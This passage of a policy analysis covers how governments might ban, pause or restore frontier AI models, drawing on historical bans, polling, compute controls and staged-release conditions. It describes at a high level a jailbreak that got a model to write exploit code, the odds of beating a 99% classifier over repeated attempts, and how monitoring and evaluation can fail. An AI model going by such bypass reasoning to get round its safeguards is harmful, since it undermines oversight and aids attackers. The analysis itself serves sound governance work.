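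Political support also lasted in the two clear successes, where people lost little, but not in the two clear failures, where millions lost something they used every day. India's ban on TikTok shows that dependence on a technology does not always defeat a ban. India banned the app, which had about 200 million users there, in June 2020, two weeks after Chinese troops killed 20 Indian soldiers in a border clash. The ban was still in force five years later. Anger at China supported the ban, and Instagram launched a rival video service in India within days.

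Six chosen cases can suggest this pattern but cannot prove it. Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible combinations of answers, and six cases cover at most six of them. The classification is also debatable. Someone who thinks Congress only wanted TikTok sold could count that law as a success, and the MAX grounding was always meant to end.

A sixth factor, visible harm, might explain the results just as well. The crashes had killed people and scientists had measured the hole in the ozone layer, whereas the government's case against TikTok rested mainly on what China might do later. The drilling moratorium failed in court despite visible harm, but such harm probably makes the public more patient with a ban. A government that bans an AI model it cannot inspect will often have to justify the ban by pointing to harm that has not yet happened.

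### Copying and control points

An important difference between AI and all six cases is that anyone with a single remaining copy of a model's weights can use it to replace every deleted copy. By contrast, if one airline in a hundred had ignored the 737 MAX grounding, only about 1% of the danger would have remained.

A ban on weights that have already spread therefore needs nearly perfect compliance. Suppose that each of N holders obeys with probability c, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is

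c^N

If each party independently has a 99% chance of complying with a ban, the chance that all of them comply is 98% for two app stores, 55% for 59 airlines, and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 people who have downloaded a model. The Montreal Protocol had an easier task, even with the gas already inside refrigerators, because that gas leaks away over the years and its owners can't duplicate it, whereas model weights can be copied and don't wear out.

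Anyone who copies a model still needs computers to run it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes of memory. That takes eight data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes each, or 32 home graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each, not counting the extra memory the model needs while running. Serving millions of people takes thousands of chips, in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Bitcoin's software is also free to copy, but China shut down most of its Bitcoin mining within months by targeting the machines and their power supply.

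The Bitcoin case only partly supports this reply. Mining moved abroad, and AI services could do the same and still serve customers in the country that banned them. Miners also have to run machines day and night to make money, while a criminal who wants one piece of attack code may need a model for only an afternoon.

Controlling AI through large computers also becomes less effective as models shrink. If engineers halved the memory needed for a given ability every year, a model as capable as the 1,000-gigabyte one would fit on a single 32-gigabyte card after five years. A ban can lose its effect sooner if another developer publishes an equally capable model. If that happens nine months after the ban, the ban has kept that ability out of general reach for at most nine months.

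Control points can therefore limit mass use of the largest models while those models need data centres. They offer much less protection against a few determined people who have a copy of a model. Officials should decide which danger a ban is meant to address, because a ban that removes 95% of use may reduce fraud enough to succeed but still leave someone able to make a pathogen.

### Public support for a pause

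Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 63% of adults chose "too quickly" and only 2% "too slowly" (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In October, the Associated Press's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported 64% for "too fast", 27% for "about right" and 8% for "too slow". In the same poll, eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

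CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarized its September poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Support for a pause or ban depends heavily on the alternative.

The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, just before the order against Anthropic (*AI Toplines*, 2026). The poll described a ban under which building systems more powerful than existing ones would be "made illegal for the time being", until research proved them safe. Voters chose this ban over no regulation by 63% to 17%. But when the alternative was "regulatory guardrails", 66% chose the guardrails and 21% chose the ban. The institute, which favours stronger oversight of AI, concludes in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that the 63% were mostly rejecting an absence of rules.

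The poll's guardrails option described safety measures that would prevent people from using AI to create bioweapons and prevent AI from evading human control. No government can currently verify that safety measures would do either for a frontier model. The poll therefore doesn't show what voters would choose if they knew that officials could require guardrails but could not check that they worked.

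Support for a pause is higher when the question offers no alternative. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a summer 2025 survey of 1,509 adults in which 67% favoured and 16% opposed a temporary halt to work on AI that could do most tasks better than people, to last until tougher rules were in place. In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. But the proposal combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so the result doesn't measure how many people wanted only one of them. Klaassen and Frazier cite a Politico poll from the same month in which half of adults wanted development paused.

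An off switch is more popular than any ban. In the June poll, 86% agreed that "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." People tend to agree with a statement when a pollster offers no competing one, and this statement included no drawbacks. It also did not specify who would use the switch or whether it would act on chips, the developer's service or a data centre's power supply. A voter could support the switch and still be furious when it cut off a service she used at work.

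Support for a ban may not be deep. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but just 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Officials can't count on such voters to defend a ban against people who would lose money or a familiar tool because of it.

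Support could also fall as more people use AI. A July survey of 1,000 registered voters by Third Way, a centre-left think tank, found that 31% viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports the reverse among daily users, with 55% favourable and 30% unfavourable. People who already like AI are more likely to use it, so the survey can't show that using it changes people's minds. Even among daily users, only 3% said AI needed no regulation.

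Fear of losing to China is the usual argument against a pause, but it seems less persuasive to voters than to politicians. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that voters consistently preferred rules on AI even if the United States might lose its lead. Politicians have been more willing to restrict data centres than AI models. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that likely Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding Sanders's proposal to pause AI. The Republican nominees for senator in Michigan and governor in Pennsylvania, and the Democratic nominee for governor in Ohio, all supported some kind of pause on new data centres. In Whittaker's survey, 65% of voters agreed with such a pause, though it ranked near the bottom of the policies tested.

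A moratorium on new data centres also fits the historical pattern better than a ban on chatbots. Few companies build data centres, construction sites are easy to see, and nobody yet depends on the centres that haven't been built. But a moratorium would only slow the growth of computing power, and models already running would continue as before.

### Three AI targets

If a government bans a frontier model that one company serves, only the developer and its cloud partners have to comply. Outsiders can check by trying to use the model, but they can't easily check whether the developer still uses it internally. A ban with a sound legal basis could last for months if similar models remain on sale, because most customers would have a substitute. The drilling case suggests that the government should also explain, with evidence its own experts support, why this model is more dangerous than its rivals.

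A ban on every frontier model would be much harder to keep. Well over a billion people use AI services each week, and many would lose their tool and its nearest substitutes on the same day, as Nepal's users did. A ban only on models stronger than those on sale would avoid most of this problem, because nobody has built a business or a habit around the stronger models. It would resemble the drilling moratorium, which stopped new wells and left existing ones running. This is also the ban described in the June poll. It would still deprive people of future benefits, as Koonin objects.

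The industry's position could help. According to Perez, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called in July for an international capacity to pace AI development. In September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for evaluators inside the companies and coordinated checkpoints. DuPont's change of mind helped the ozone treaty, but DuPont had a replacement product to sell. An AI company that holds back its best model has only older models to offer, and investors may press it to release the model if a rival doesn't hold back too.

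Once people have downloaded a published open-weight model, nobody knows how many of them must comply with a ban, and officials can rarely see whether they do. Unusual electricity use can reveal a hidden Bitcoin mine, but a small model on a home computer uses no more power than a video game. People can usually switch to other published models, which makes the ban less painful but also less useful. Companies that have built products on the model would oppose the ban, and American publishers could challenge it on free-speech grounds.

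Orders to websites and cloud companies would reduce open commercial use, much as China's ban reduced cryptocurrency mining, but would have little effect on private use. Banning the publication of a model is far more likely to work than recalling one already published, provided that no equally capable model is published abroad.

**Nudification apps.** A ban on a use can hold even if the underlying technology has spread, because officials don't need to recover every copy of an image model. Many small operators run nudification apps, but they rely on larger companies. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 nudification websites in 2025 and found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages, and 54 used Google's login system. The apps also have to advertise to find customers, which makes them visible to the authorities.

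Nearly all five questions have favourable answers for the EU's new ban on apps that make fake nude pictures. Ordinary photo editors remain available for every legitimate purpose, and few people would publicly defend a right to make such pictures of their classmates. Only two members of the US House voted against the 2025 law that criminalised publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. People with a published image model can still make fake nudes at home, so the number of victims will not fall to zero. Better measures of success are how many people the remaining apps reach and how many victims report new images each year.

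## Lifting a ban or replacing it with conditions

An official who signs a ban or a stop order should decide at the same time who may lift it, on what evidence, in what stages and by what date. These decisions get harder afterwards, because the public will blame whoever lets a system back if it then does harm, but hardly anyone will blame an official for the benefits lost while it stayed off. The developer also can't begin a repair until it knows what the repair has to achieve. Yet Perez finds that current rules on stopping AI "almost entirely neglect" the return to service. None of the forty instruments in his survey specifies who may authorise it or what evidence that person needs.

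Officials tend to set the conditions for lifting a ban after it has begun, as they did with Fable 5, ChatGPT in Italy and the Boeing 737 MAX. These conditions may address all of the danger that led to the ban, or only the parts that someone can check.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Lutnick's letter of 12 June set no conditions for lifting the controls, so Anthropic and the government worked them out in daily talks. The talks began with Amazon's report on the bypass. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small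 Anthropic model.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers for danger, to recognise Amazon's technique. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. The government's testing centre, CAISI, tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the government, because the old safeguards were in place when Lutnick acted.

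The models returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for these partners. Mythos has fewer built-in safeguards than Fable, so the government allowed the more dangerous version back first, relying on knowing who would use it.

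On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

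The classifier addressed the bypass, but the terms did little about the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, which was the legal basis for the order. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the letter of 30 June cited a new evaluation of that risk. But foreigners could use Fable again, and none of the reported commitments required Anthropic to check who they were. Officials also have no clear way to test whether a promise to cooperate on protocols has been kept, though they can verify that a report of malicious activity has arrived.

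Other developers learned little about how to avoid the same treatment. After the partial return, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. Lutnick later wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), a standard no company could test its own model against.

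### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's Garante gave several reasons for its order of 30 March 2023. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no clear legal basis for training on it. ChatGPT also produced false information about real people, and nothing stopped children from using it. A fault ten days earlier had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details.

On 11 April the Garante set out its terms, with a deadline for each. By 30 April OpenAI had to publish a notice about its use of data, state a different legal basis for training, and ask users their age. It also had to let people object to the use of their data and have errors corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible. A publicity campaign was due by 15 May, a plan for a stronger age check by 31 May, and the check itself by 30 September. OpenAI met the first deadline two days early and restored the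 service.

This way of lifting a ban was better designed than the American one, because OpenAI knew exactly what it had to do and could leave the slower work until after the service returned. The terms dealt well with the complaint about secrecy but only partly with the complaint about false information, since OpenAI said it could not yet correct the model's output about a person and offered deletion instead. A ten-year-old could pass the first age check, which only asked users to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent.

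The Garante let ChatGPT return before deciding whether its original training was lawful. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million over its use of personal data and lack of age checks, and OpenAI contested the decision. Restoring access before ruling was reasonable for harms that build up slowly and that a regulator can still punish, but it would be a bad approach for a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

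### The 737 MAX and the 787

In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor reported that the nose was too high, and flight-control software repeatedly pushed it down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lifted its grounding on 18 November 2020 with a directive that listed the work each plane needed before it could fly. The new software compares two sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once per event, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls. Airlines also had to separate some wiring, test the sensors and make a trial flight with each plane, and pilots had to train in a simulator. FAA inspectors checked each newly built MAX instead of leaving this to Boeing.

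These conditions addressed the reason for the grounding because engineers understood how the sensor, the software and the pilots had interacted. Perez points out that the order set no date for the planes' return. It hardly needed one, since engineers could specify a repair and inspectors could verify it.

The earlier grounding of the Boeing 787 is a closer parallel to AI. The FAA grounded the plane in January 2013 after batteries on two of them overheated. Investigators still did not know the cause when the 787 returned to service that April. Boeing had improved the battery's insulation and put the battery in a steel box with a vent to the outside, which would limit the damage from a fire whatever its cause. When a battery cell failed in Tokyo the next year, the box contained the failure. A government that cannot find out why an AI agent misbehaves can similarly limit the damage by restricting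 the agent's accounts, tools and spending.

Even a well-understood repair fixes only the fault it was designed for. The conditions set in 2020 removed the cause of the two 737 MAX crashes, but they were not evidence that the plane had no other faults. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it, and the FAA grounded 171 planes until airlines had inspected them.

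### What one repaired bypass establishes

Fixing one bypass in an AI model does not show that the model has no others. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* described the Fable bypass as "now addressed", which is fair for the technique that Amazon reported. But Anthropic expects people to find more bypasses in Fable.

Even the repaired route may not be fully closed. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

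1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 100 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. The real danger is probably smaller, because Anthropic can suspend an account that keeps trying, and it expects the rare answers that get through to be too vague to help an attacker. But the 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, so it can't be used to predict how well the filter would block a different one.

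Long testing without a failure is better evidence, but it also has limits. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate there is a 5% chance that every attempt would fail. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, reports that 198,000 attempts had produced no universal bypass of one of Anthropic's defences by January 2026 (CNAS, 2026). By this estimate, up to one attempt in 66,000 might still succeed, or about 150 in ten million attempts by the public. Attackers also invent new methods. In February 2026, Britain's AISI developed a stronger one, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, for models whose internals the attacker can't see.

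If officials demand a fix for every bypass, each fix will make the model less useful. Fable's new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a critic who argued that Anthropic could not remove the ability behind the disputed prompts "without making the model worse at fixing bugs".

Officials therefore need a way to decide which bypasses matter. Anthropic is drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort those attacks take, and how easily someone could find the technique. The June bypass would score low on added ability if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right.

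A regulator could order a stop when the score is above a set level and lift the order when the score falls below it. The regulator should do the scoring itself, because the companies drafting the scale would be scored on it. Mayer Brown suggests another way to make the threshold public, which is for the Commerce Department to identify the technical features that concern it and publish them in a holding category of the export rules.

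### Limits on users and uses

A government that can only partly inspect a model can allow the users and uses it can check. For some work, the user matters more than the request, since a security tester hired by a bank to break into its systems asks a model for the same help as a thief. Anthropic explains that the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The company expected Fable to block such requests until it could limit them to known users.

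To enforce this condition, an inspector must be able to see who the user is, whose system the user is working on, and whether its owner agreed. The inspector does not need to understand how the model works. But the condition does not address a model that misbehaves on its own, and a thief who steals an approved tester's password gets the tester's access.

The check becomes a formality if users only have to tick a box marked "I am authorised", or if an approved company lets its contractors share one login. Anyone not on the list is still banned, and the ban can last indefinitely if nobody has to answer their applications. According to Axios, Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list for Mythos "at any time", so a water company on it could not safely rely on the model for its defences. A regulator can reduce these last two problems by publishing the criteria for admission, deciding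 applications by a deadline, and giving notice before it removes anyone.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer serves a small group first and a larger one if nothing goes wrong. The regulator needs to know how many times people used the system and how many incidents occurred, and it should get some incident reports from users. It also has to decide beforehand what result would justify the next stage.

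By the 3/n formula, a trial stage of 30,000 sessions without an incident is still consistent with a rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, a full service handling 100 million sessions a day would have 10,000 incidents daily. Small trials are therefore useful for finding common faults, but they provide little evidence about rare ones.

California licenses driverless cars in stages, starting with a safety driver on board. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits but let it continue testing with safety drivers. Moving the company back a stage was a sensible middle course, but it depended on honest reports, and Cruise later admitted filing a false one with federal investigators.

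The suspension of Cruise's driverless permits had no time limit, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had recovered them. A limited stage of release can fail in the opposite way, by ending on schedule whatever happens during it. Outsiders can't rule this out for OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, because officials published no test results.

### Outside assessment

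A government can also make release depend on a report by someone other than the developer. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that evaluators could not have financial ties to the developer, and that a system of ratings and assignments would stop companies from seeking out lenient evaluators.

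The assessor must be able to test the same version that customers will get, repeat the developer's own tests, and switch off the safeguards to find out what the model can do without them. The assessor's report should also list what nobody tested. Since tests reveal some dangers and miss others, the government should ask the assessor specific questions. If it asks whether the model is safe in general, an honest assessor can never say yes, and the condition becomes an indefinite ban.

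Aviation shows that certification can become a formality when a regulator delegates it. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the MAX's original certification, and FAA staff did not fully understand the software that later caused the crashes. Connecticut will try a cautious form of delegation for AI from 2027 to 2030. Perez explains that the state may approve up to five organisations to verify models against safety standards. Companies take part voluntarily, and the results can serve as evidence in some private injury lawsuits. The state cannot use the results in its own enforcement, so a verifier could find a serious danger without giving the state grounds to act on it.

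### Evaluators inside the company

An outside assessor usually sees a finished model for a few weeks. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies permanently. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic would go first. The evaluators would have the same access as employees and a right to publish, according to Perez, and OpenAI promised a similar arrangement.

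Amodei's main reason was that Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, a critical essay on company documentation, considers this a significant admission. Someone who works in the building can notice what a report left out, but only if they can see unreleased models in internal use, alerts from monitoring systems, and staff arguments before a release. If the developer's own researchers can't explain a model's behaviour, that person probably can't either.

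Having inspectors on site also doesn't guarantee that they will find problems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. They were working at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while acid ate a hole the size of a football into the reactor's lid, and nobody discovered it until March 2002. The commission limits how long inspectors stay at one plant, because people who work together for years tend to trust each other. AI evaluators would also be tempted to trust the staff they work with, and many might hope for a job at the company.

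The promises by Anthropic and OpenAI rest on contracts, which the companies could decline to renew. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would instead place government evaluators in the companies by law. A company could not dismiss these evaluators, but a president could pressure them, so they would need protection from both the companies and the president. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for legislation, Amodei (2026) writes that risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Evaluators who can only publish their findings cannot require a developer to do so.

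Giving her a veto creates the opposite problem. If she will be blamed for a bad approval but not for a needless delay, she has a reason to keep asking for more tests. A law could let her delay a release for two weeks on her own judgment. The regulator would then have to confirm the delay with written reasons or let the release go ahead.

### Writing the exit into the order

Suppose a regulator stops a public model because of a reported bypass, under a law that requires written findings after 3 days and a judge's approval after 30. The order could set this timetable:

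1. **Day 1.** The developer receives the evidence. Its security staff keep their access, including foreign employees, so that they can work on a repair.
2. **Day 3.** The regulator issues its findings and states the danger as a question that testers can answer, such as "Does this technique produce working attack code that other models on sale can't?" If it can't do so, the order ends.
3. **Day 10.** Testers whom the regulator has chosen report on the original technique, on variations of it, and on rival models given the same tasks. If rivals do as well, the model returns, or the regulator explains why it isn't stopping them too.
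4. **Day 14.** Approved defenders regain access, provided that the developer can verify who they are and keep logs of what they do.
5. **Day 21.** Testers try the repaired model, including with methods the developer has not seen. A named official then decides whether it returns fully, returns with limits, or stays off.
6. **Day 30.** The order lapses unless a judge extends it.

The hardest case is when the testers still can't answer the question on day 30. If the possible harm is limited and reversible, the model should return with restrictions on its users and a date for reviewing those restrictions. If the harm could be catastrophic, a judge might reasonably extend the stop. The regulator should then tell the judge what research or access could answer the question, and how long that would take. If the regulator can't name any, the legislature should decide whether to ban the model.
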